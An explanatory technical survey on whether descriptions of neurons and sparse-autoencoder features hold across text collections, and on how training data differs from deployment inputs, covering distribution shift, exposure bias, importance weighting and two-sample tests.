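| Quora | A question about the meaning of Eric Clapton's song "Angel" | Questions about song titles |
| Wikipedia question-answering passages | A report that Everton football club began talks about a stadium on 16 June 2006 | Dated events |
| Novels | A character takes a walkie-talkie out of a coat | People taking out objects |

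Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, so the last two rows come from the kinds of text BERT learned from. A description based only on the Wikipedia part of the training data would have been wrong about the novels, so it could fail even if users' inputs resembled the training data.

### Random sentences as a control

To check whether neuron 221 was an exception and whether the patterns were real, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators read sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Two people read each set, and a pattern counted only if it appeared in at least three of the ten sentences.

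| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

The control shows that the patterns in the top sentences are mostly real, since both readers rarely found a pattern in the same random set. Two readers are better than one because, going by these figures, a single reader would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Geva and colleagues used neither a random control nor a second reader.

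The random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, just as Szegedy and colleagues had found with images.

After the researchers grouped patterns that meant the same thing, each neuron had an average of about 2.5 patterns across the four collections. A neuron with a single consistent meaning would have one. The 25 neuron sets span all four collections, so this average probably comes from only about six neurons. The patterns also look much like lists of each collection's contents. Annotators found relationship advice and school exam questions on Quora, population statistics and school districts in Wikipedia, and flirtation and medieval Europe in the novels.

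### Why one neuron gives several patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers.

We can picture each sentence as a dot on a sheet of paper, with similar sentences close together. A neuron corresponds to a direction on the sheet, say to the right, and a sentence's activation is how far right its dot lies. If the Quora questions form a patch near the top and the sentences from the novels form one near the bottom, the ten highest-activating questions lie at the right edge of the upper patch, and the ten highest-activating sentences from the novels lie at the right edge of the lower one. The two groups can activate the neuron equally strongly and still have nothing in common.

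The second cause, local semantic coherence, explains why a top ten has a pattern at all. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. This fits the result for random directions. To test this explanation, the researchers compared how similar the top ten were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The two matched better for sets with a pattern (an average overlap score of 0.026) than for sets without one (0.010). This test alone doesn't show whether a set is just a cluster of neighbours or reflects a concept that the neuron tracks.

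The third cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6, although the annotators did not all read the same sets.

On the same sheet of paper, a concept can take three forms:

- A global concept becomes more common as one moves right, from any starting point.
- A dataset-level concept becomes more common to the right only within one patch, such as the Quora questions.
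- A local concept is a cluster, such as a group of sentences about mathematics, and no direction leads to steadily more of it.

Only a global concept supports a description that holds in all four collections. The top ten can look alike in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at the rest of the ranking. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each collection into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time (2 of the 120 possible orders). They found such trends for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce far fewer in all four, so BERT does have global directions. However, only about one trend in fourteen held in all four collections, and the tokens with the most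 trends were mainly grammatical words such as "can", "is" and "was", not the topics that annotators wrote down.

Unusual sentences contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a lyric in Dr. Dre's "Still D.R.E." was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and several neurons had top tens full of nested quotation marks. "Song titles" may therefore describe Quora's oddest questions better than it describes neuron 221. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%, of sentences.

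### SAE features in four collections

SAEs are supposed to produce features with a single meaning, which should make descriptions more consistent between collections. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the small model Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Both SAEs were trained on the Pile. The researchers took 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of four collections: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. For each feature, Google's Gemini Flash wrote a separate description from the ten highest-scoring passages in each collection.

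Two features show how differently this can turn out:

| Collection | Apertus feature 4081 | Pythia feature 7223 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Titles, headings and opening sentences | Species of bacteria, often in the context of infection |
| C4 | The end of a phrase | Diseases, viruses and bacteria |
| Wikipedia | Passive constructions with "by" | Diseases, infections and medical conditions |
| GitHub code | Assembly-language code, especially comments | Computer viruses |

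The first feature shows the same pattern as neuron 221. The second seems to represent something like infection in general. Only the code collection shows that it extends to computers, so using a second collection improved the description instead of contradicting it.

The researchers then asked whether features that score well in one collection also score well in another. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 when every feature keeps its score across collections and 0 when the scores reflect no lasting differences between features, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. Values under 0.5 are usually considered poor. The table shows the results for three of the scores they tested, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

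| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples from the Pile | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly affected simulation and detection scores, but changing the text collection or the examples almost completely changed how the features ranked on those scores. This change was not visible in the averages; Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 in all four collections.

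The ten best-explained features also differed between collections. About 190 features were active in every collection, so two top-ten lists drawn from them at random would share about half a feature on average. Lists ranked by simulation score overlapped no more than that. Lists ranked by detection score shared about two features for Pythia and four for Apertus. A researcher who picked the best-explained features for further study would therefore pick mostly different ones depending on the collection.

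Some of the score differences between collections could reflect real differences in the text. A feature may respond to something in Wikipedia that never occurs in code, in which case its score should change. But van der Ben and colleagues point out that reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The random draws are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they all came from the Pile and their scores were mostly about as unreliable as those from different collections. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description from all five draws, something like "algebraic equations and variable assignments", yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

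Much of the noise probably comes from the tests being small. Each detection score used ten activating passages and ten others. With 20 passages, chance alone can shift a score of 0.65 by roughly 0.1, while the standard deviation between Pythia's features on the Pile was only 0.09. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature, which cuts this error by about two thirds. The low reliability is therefore a serious problem for small tests, but we can't infer much from it about how many features really change their meaning between collections.

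A direct test would use the description from one collection to predict activations in another. Here each description was tested only on text from its own collection, where even an illusory description can score well. Another Apertus feature had four unrelated descriptions, about headings, physical properties, attributed statements and assembly code, all with simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Comparing the wording automatically doesn't reveal the problem either. The four descriptions of feature 4081 had an average similarity of 0.81 according to a small text-embedding model, not far below the 0.84 that was typical of Pythia's features.

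Of 258 Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample, only 215 were also active in the Wikipedia sample. A larger Wikipedia sample would activate some of the other 43, but this one contains no examples from which to describe them.

### The text that trains the SAE

With SAEs, the choice of text matters both when researchers train the features and when they examine them. The training text often differs from the text that researchers later study. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained an SAE on the activity of GPT-4o's base model (the version before chat training) as it processed 136 billion tokens of pre-training documents. They then applied the SAE to later versions of the model as they processed chat conversations.

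Measuring the effect of the training text requires knowing how much SAEs differ when the text stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a counterpart with similar weights (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features still had good descriptions. An SAE therefore gives one of many possible lists of features, and two SAEs trained on different text would differ a lot even if the text had no effect.

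*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the small model Pythia-70m. One was trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a public web collection, and another on 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile. Some of their features were similar and others were not, but the two SAEs also differed in their amount of training and in how many features could be active at once. A fairer comparison, between RedPajama and another web collection at 100 million tokens each, gave the same mixed result. The paper concludes that SAEs depend heavily on their data, but chance differences between training runs could explain part of the mismatch.

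Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how chat models decline harmful requests. They subtracted a model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average activity on harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusing. They then checked how well an SAE could reproduce this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. With an SAE trained on the base model, the reproduced direction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original, an angle of about 31 degrees. After further training the same SAE on a collection of a million chat conversations, the cosine rose to 0.98, or about 11 degrees.

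A standard measure of quality differed little between the two SAEs. Researchers commonly replace a model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and report what share of the model's performance remains. On the model's own replies, this share was 98% to 99% for the base SAE and about 100% for the chat SAE. But the added prediction error, averaged over the five layers tested, fell from about 0.15 to 0.03. This drop barely changes the percentage because the percentage is calculated relative to the much larger error caused by deleting the activity altogether.

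Chat text may not explain all of the chat SAE's improvement, because that SAE had also trained for longer. Its error fell somewhat on the Pile too, from 0.24 to 0.18. Training another copy on the same amount of extra web text would have separated the two effects. On harmful prompts, the chat SAE's error was no lower than the base SAE's. Still, the result suggests that an SAE trained on ordinary documents can look nearly perfect and yet distort the behaviour a researcher wants to study.

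### Training an SAE on the model's own text

Companies often don't disclose what their models were trained on, so researchers can't always train an SAE on the same text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had the model generate the text instead. They gave it only the marker that opens a text, then trained an SAE on about 100 million tokens of what it wrote. They reasoned that a model's own writing reflects what it learned and contains little that is unlike its training text.

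They trained SAEs in pairs from different random starting points and measured the share of features the two had in common. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% with self-generated text and between 13% and 22% with three collections of instructions and answers, which Pythia had not trained to follow. For Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction collections did practically as well as self-generated text, at 71%. Web text was harder to beat:

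| Model | Self-generated | The Pile | FineWeb (web text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 11% | 9% |

Self-generated text did slightly worse than the Pile for every model and beat FineWeb only for GPT-2. A likely reason is lack of variety. The first tokens of Gemma's generated texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary, so whole kinds of document may be missing.

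The method did better on what Cho and colleagues call fake features, which activate on more than 10% of random token strings. SAEs trained on self-generated text had fewer of these in five of seven models. The two exceptions were Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile itself. This suggests that self-generated text is a useful substitute when the training data is secret but offers little when it is public. However, the team trained only two SAEs per condition and didn't check whether people could interpret the features.

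*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can work well with much less data than is now usual, but that good reconstruction does not guarantee that different runs will find the same features. Even perfect self-generated text would resemble what the model writes without a prompt, which may look nothing like what its users type.

### Whether selected neurons or broader text avoid the problem

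Neo and colleagues suggest that their own work on GPT-2 and Pythia may escape the illusion because they studied only next-token neurons, whose output weights strongly favour one particular token. They argue that such a neuron is likely to do the same job in any text. This is plausible for the neuron's output, because the output weights don't change with the input, but less convincing for what activates the neuron, which is what top examples show. The argument also leaves out nearly all of the model's neurons, as they selected only 200 of about 184,000 in GPT-2 Large.

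Their other reason is that they drew their top examples from the Pile, which combines many sources, including books, code and academic writing. Of 50 sets of top examples, all came from at least two of these sources, and 36 came from four or more. A pattern found across four kinds of text is better evidence than one found only in text from Quora. But they acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and that they did not look at examples below the top ones.

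The BERT results suggest that this could happen often. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations for the same neuron in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection scored higher than every top sentence from the other. In those cases, merging the two collections would give a top ten drawn entirely from the higher-scoring one. This would hide the contradiction, but the description would be just as wrong for half the text. Reading the top sentences from each collection separately avoids this problem but takes more reading.

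No public collection includes everything a deployed model receives. Yeo and colleagues found that the refusal features in Gemma and Llama were most active near the end of the prompt, on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. When they removed those markers, the activations dropped sharply. The Pile, a text collection from 2020, doesn't contain the markers. The automatic description of one refusal feature, based on ordinary text, is "words and phrases related to safety and suitability in usage contexts". Its examples, which include a warning about a home remedy, give no sign that the feature helps the model refuse requests in a chat.

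## Conditions under which training data represents deployment inputs

A description that fits a unit on all of the training data can still fail on the text that users send. It carries over, apart from sampling error, in one ideal case, where every training passage and every deployment input is drawn independently from the same distribution. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) shows that a fixed model's average error on such a sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on new inputs, neither too high nor too low on average. The same reasoning applies to coverage, so if 80% of the activating training passages fit a description, about 80% of the activating deployment inputs should fit it too.

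Training data falls short of this ideal even before anyone uses the model. A web collection may contain a thousand copies of one news article, which are not independent and carry little more information than one copy. Training also fits the weights to the training passages, so the model may respond differently to new text from the same source. Text held back from training, like the validation set that Geva and colleagues used, avoids the second problem but not the first. A difference between the training text and what users write matters more than either problem.

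### Changes in the mix of inputs

The training data may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. Suppose a model's training text is 90% recipes and 10% medical advice, but a pharmacy's customers use it for medical advice 90% of the time and recipes 10% of the time. Both kinds of input appear in training, but averages over the training text are misleading because they mostly reflect recipes. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, calls this a subpopulation shift. It typically scores a model by its worst result on any group, because a model can have a good average and still do poorly on a group that is rare in training and common in use.

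Other inputs belong to kinds that never occurred in training. If the pharmacy's customers start writing in Welsh and the training text contained none, searching that text cannot show how a unit responds to Welsh. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions based on training data still fit unfamiliar inputs, using image classifiers. A language model that can read images described each SAE feature from the 25 training images that activated it most. The researchers then checked whether each new image matched the descriptions of the features it activated. The match tended to be better for images like the training data than for unfamiliar subjects or altered versions of familiar ones, though the gap varied between layers. Part of the gap could arise because a corrupted photograph is harder to judge.

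Inputs also change over time. The training data of a model from 2024 contains nothing about the results of the 2026 elections, but users will ask about them. Researchers have measured this drift in prompts and text collections. The correct answer to an old question, such as "Who is the prime minister?", can also change.

Statisticians classify shifts by what stays the same. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same distribution of correct answers. Kimura and Hino trace the term to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. In a target shift, the mix of answers changes, but each answer keeps the same distribution of inputs. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms. The question about the prime minister fits neither definition, because the answer to the same input changes.

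Unlike the correct answer to an input, a unit's activation on that input cannot change while the weights stay fixed. The unit can therefore become more or less active overall only if the mix of inputs changes, and a researcher who knows the new mix can in principle correct for the change.

### Users who respond to the model

The mix of inputs depends partly on the model, because people change what they write to suit it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The DALL-E 3 group produced closer copies. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people writing prompts that made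 better use of the newer model.

Prompts collected with an old model are therefore a biased sample of what its successor will receive, which is a problem for forecasts that replay old conversations. In this experiment, the bias appeared within a 25-minute session. Software can also change the inputs. For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3, so the image model received GPT-4's wording instead of the user's.

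Attackers adapt as well, but they look for inputs on which the model does badly. Suppose one string in a billion makes a chat model reveal private data. A random sample of prompts would almost never include it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and post it for others to copy. Its frequency in the training data then doesn't predict its frequency in use.

Deploying a model can also change the behaviour that its training data recorded. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Data collected before deployment comes from a different distribution, unless deployment changes nothing.

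A formula from Perdomo and colleagues shows the effect of retraining. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers default, and each percentage point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the real rate. A model that correctly predicts 70% from past data raises the rate to 74% once the bank acts on it. A retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%, and further rounds settle at 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data distribution responds weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl). Without those conditions, it can fail to settle. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the guarantee doesn't extend to language models.

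A chat model could have similar effects. If it answers legal questions well, people may ask it more of them. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests treating attacks as another example, since an attacker alters an input to get a different result from the deployed model.

### Exposure bias

A deployed language model generates part of its own input. It writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the prefix and predicting the next one, so when it predicts the 500th token of an answer, the prefix contains 499 tokens it generated. In ordinary training, the prefix always comes from the real text, even where the model would have chosen different tokens. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces this practice, known as teacher forcing, to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

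*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "exposure bias" for the mismatch that arises because training exposes a model to real text but not to its own predictions. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had described the same problem a few months earlier, warning that one early mistake can lead to a prefix unlike any in training, where further mistakes are likely. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that the total error can grow with the square of the text's length in the worst case. For example, if a model makes a mistake at 0.1% of positions when it reads real prefixes, it averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 tokens. If every token after its first mistake is also wrong, the average for a 100-token text is about 5.

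As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues chose at random, for each token in training, whether to feed the model the real previous token or its own prediction, and they used its predictions more often as training went on. On image captions, this raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own predictions from the start lowered it to 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the method. If the real text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next training target is still the fifth word of the real text, "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

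Exposure bias damaged ordinary prose less than many researchers had expected. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103, the collection that Geva and colleagues used. They compared its continuations of real text with its continuations of its own text. Real prefixes improved the scores for quality and diversity by less than 1%, and the model wrote fairly good text even after a prefix of shuffled words. But many different sentences can acceptably continue an encyclopaedia article, so the model has plenty of room to recover from a mistake in this kind of writing.

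In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task with one right answer at each turn. They gave the models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and counted a new answer as correct if it properly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but also got worse after errors. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not get worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards success over plausible continuation, or that earlier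 turns influenced these models less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the prefix.

Many developers now train models partly on text the models write themselves. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model supplies the target at each token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to compressed models. The method trains the student on text closer to what it will produce in use, but it can leave the teacher continuing text unlike its own. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher that performs well alone may still give unreliable guidance on a student's prefixes. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between prefixes the student would write and prefixes the teacher can handle.

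Top examples taken from web text show how a unit responds to prefixes the model didn't write. A unit that responds to the model's own earlier mistakes might hardly activate on that text. Running the model on conversations it took part in would include prefixes that contain such mistakes.

### Several training sets

A chat model learns from several training distributions, each of which resembles deployment in a different way. Developers usually train it first on web text and other documents, then on examples of instructions and good replies, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

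| Training set | Closest to deployment in | Furthest from deployment in |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and documents | Range of topics and styles | Format, since most of it is not a conversation with an assistant |
| Instruction data | Chat format and kinds of request | Authorship, since people or other models wrote many of the replies |
| Reinforcement-learning episodes | Prefixes, since the model writes its own replies | Choice of tasks, which favours those that are easy to grade |

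Searching the three sets separately is better than pooling them, as with the collections in the BERT study. Web text is usually so much larger than the other two sets that it could fill the top of a pooled ranking even for a unit that matters mainly in chat, such as one of Yeo and colleagues' refusal features. The later sets may include real conversations, but only if the developer has them and chooses to use them.

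### Correcting for a different mix

If a researcher knows how the mix has changed, importance weighting can correct averages over the training data. For any quantity g(x) that depends only on the input x,

average of g(x) in deployment = average of w(x) · g(x) in training, where w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

An input that is nine times as common in deployment as in training gets a weight of nine. The formula requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment must also have some chance of occurring in training. Where p_train is zero, the weight is undefined because it divides by zero, and there are no training examples to weight. Importance weighting therefore can't help with the customers who write in Welsh, since p_train is zero for their messages.

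Suppose a researcher has 1,000 training passages, 90% from an encyclopaedia and 10% from chats, while in deployment 10% of inputs come from an encyclopaedia and 90% from chats. The last two rows give invented figures for one unit and its description.

| | Encyclopaedia | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages | 900 | 100 |
| Share in deployment | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 |
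| Passages that activate the unit | 90 | 10 |
| Of those, passages that fit the description | 81 | 2 |

In the training data, the description fits 83 of the 100 activating passages, so coverage is 83%. In deployment, the weighted estimate of coverage is (81/9 + 2 × 9) / (90/9 + 10 × 9) = 27/100, or 27%, even though the unit has not changed.

This correction comes at a price, because a few passages now carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

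(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = (900/9 + 100 × 9)² / (900/81 + 100 × 81) = 1,000,000 / 8,111 ≈ 123

The 1,000 weighted passages give about as precise an estimate as 123 passages taken directly from deployment. The estimate of 27% is even less certain than that suggests, because it depends mainly on ten chat passages. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, which would put coverage in deployment between 11% and 59%.

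Comparing the two mixes on more features usually lowers the effective sample size, and Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that it can never raise it in a large sample. If the two mixes also differed in language, independently and by the same proportions, about 15 effective passages would remain out of 1,000. Kimura and Hino describe one remedy, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half gives weights of 1/3 and 3 and an effective sample size of 360. But chats then count for only half of the total weight instead of 90%, so the estimate is more stable but biased.

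The effective sample size is only a rough guide to precision. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts with the same effective sample size. The real variance matched the usual approximation in one case, was 12% higher in another and 27% lower in the third. A large effective sample size can also mean that the weights are wrong. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) simulates medical trials in which one set of weights had an effective sample size of 644 and another had 134. The first set's was larger because its formula did not pick up the shift, and its estimates had four to seven times as much bias.

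Another weakness of weighting by kind is that it assumes chats in the training data resemble chats in deployment. If the training chats are forum posts between strangers, giving them nine times the weight won't make the data represent requests to an assistant.

### What a sample of limited size can rule out

Even a representative sample can miss rare events. If an event has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the event's rate when it never occurs in n cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require this rule for side effects that don't occur in a trial.

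A unit that stays at zero on 1,000 representative passages may still be active on up to 0.3% of inputs, or up to 3,000 requests a day in a service that receives a million. In the weighted example, a unit that stayed at zero on all 100 chat passages could still be active on up to 3% of chats, and adding encyclopaedia passages would not lower that bound.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes distribution shift from the problem of small test samples. An evaluation typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a test can miss rare failures even when its queries come from the right distribution. Trying a model on a small group of real users first makes the queries more realistic, but it doesn't make the sample much larger or account for later changes in what people ask.

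The 3/n bound applies to one event that the researcher names in advance. A sample may lack many kinds of input that are each rare but common when taken together. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate their total share while working on German ciphers in the Second World War:

share of future inputs of unseen kinds ≈ (number of kinds that occur exactly once) / n

Suppose a researcher sorts 1,000 inputs by topic, and 60 topics occur only once. About 6% of future inputs should then concern topics missing from the sample, because if the researcher sets aside each input in turn and looks for its topic among the other 999, the search fails for exactly 60 of the 1,000 inputs. Each missing topic may well be rarer than the 0.3% bound, but together they make up the 6%.

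The estimated share of inputs on new topics depends on how finely the researcher sorts them. If the only topics were "cooking" and "everything else", no future input would have an unseen topic, whereas if every distinct sentence counted as a topic, nearly all future inputs would be new. Good-Turing estimation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Applied to training data, it estimates how much of another batch of training data would be new, and the share in deployment could be far higher.

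### Testing for a difference

A researcher with some deployment inputs can test whether they differ from the training data. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a method that mixes equal numbers of examples from two samples, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell the samples apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both samples come from the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%. With 200 test examples, the standard deviation due to chance is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above roughly 56% is evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level. In one experiment with about 200 test examples, the method distinguished research papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning almost every time.

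An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the samples match. The chance of detecting a real difference is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%, n is the number of test examples, z is 1.645 for a 5% test and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true accuracy is 55%, the test detects the difference only 41% of the time with 200 examples, but almost always with 2,000.

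Rare kinds of input are much harder to detect this way. If 1% of deployment inputs belong to a kind that is absent from training and the rest match perfectly, even the best possible classifier reaches only 50.5% accuracy. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 62,000 test examples. A weak classifier may also miss large differences. For example, one that only counts words cannot tell apart two samples that differ only in word order. If the test detects no difference, it therefore shows only that this classifier found none large enough to detect with this many examples.

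A classifier's success at telling the two samples apart also needs interpretation, since it might succeed only because one sample has more line breaks. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples it classifies most confidently to see how the samples differ. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) also found such classifiers helpful for judging whether a shift is harmful, but they detected shifts best by comparing the two samples' features in an already trained classifier.

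The classifier can also supply importance weights. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that the classifier's odds, multiplied by a known constant, equal the ratio of the two probabilities. When the samples are the same size, the constant is 1, so a passage with odds of nine to one of coming from deployment gets a weight of 9, like the chats in the worked example. The weights are exact only if the classifier's probabilities are right.

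Some methods check one input at a time. Karmacharya and colleagues compare the SAE features that an image activates with the average for the class the model predicts. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. On one of their two classifiers, the method failed to flag 4% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, but 84% of the images in the hardest collection.

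Comparing the unit's activations in the two samples can miss a failure of the description. The pharmacy's questions could activate the kitchen neuron as often and as strongly as recipes do, in which case the comparison would find no difference even though the description is wrong for the pharmacy's questions.

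## Studies that compare earlier data with later inputs

Researchers can measure how well one set of data represents another by training a model on each. They train a mismatched model on data from an earlier period, a particular group of users or a particular format, and test it on inputs from a later period, another group or another format. They then give the same test to a matched model, trained on data like the test inputs. The difference between the two models' scores measures how much worse a model does when its training data doesn't match the test inputs.

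The matched model is necessary because later inputs may simply be easier or harder. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions grouped by year. The scores rose over the years on questions about news articles and fell on a task of matching citations to scientific papers. Neither trend shows by itself whether a model's training data has gone out of date. When they trained their own models on web text, they therefore measured

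excess loss(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the prediction error of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. If text from 2022 is hard for every model to predict, subtracting L(2022, 2022) from L(s, 2022) removes the error due to that difficulty.

### Web text from different years

Thomas and colleagues studied FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three collections that developers use to train language models. All three draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and start in 2013. FineWeb-Edu runs to 2025, DCLM-Baseline to 2022 and Nemotron-CC to 2024.

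In each collection, the typical document became longer and easier to compress over the years, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from the 2013 mix. To measure this drift, the researchers converted documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and averaged them by year. Within one collection, the average moved about as far as DCLM was from Nemotron in 2013, or half as far as FineWeb was from DCLM. Web text from different years can therefore differ as much as collections that separate teams filtered in different ways.

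Some of the drift comes from changes in what Common Crawl collects, not from changes in the web. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl added pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two collections. AI-written text probably contributes too. In FineWeb and Nemotron, a detector's estimate of its share was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases such as "rich tapestry". But most of the other trends began years earlier.

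To test whether this drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection, using about 8.2 billion tokens per model. Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text. Models also did worse when trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the other way round.

Thomas and colleagues say little about the cause, beyond noting that time runs one way, but the definition of excess loss suggests an explanation. If each model matched its training year perfectly, L(s, t) would be −Σ pₜ(x) log pₛ(x), where pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) are the frequencies of text x in the two years. Subtracting L(t, t) then gives

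excess loss(s, t) = Σ pₜ(x) · log(pₜ(x) / pₛ(x))

Text that is common in the test year and rare in the training year makes this sum large. The opposite case adds much less, because such text seldom comes up in the test year. Suppose a new topic, such as a pandemic, grows from 0.01% of documents to 5%. With natural logarithms, the change in topic alone adds 0.26 to the sum when the model is trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one, and 0.05 when the years are swapped.

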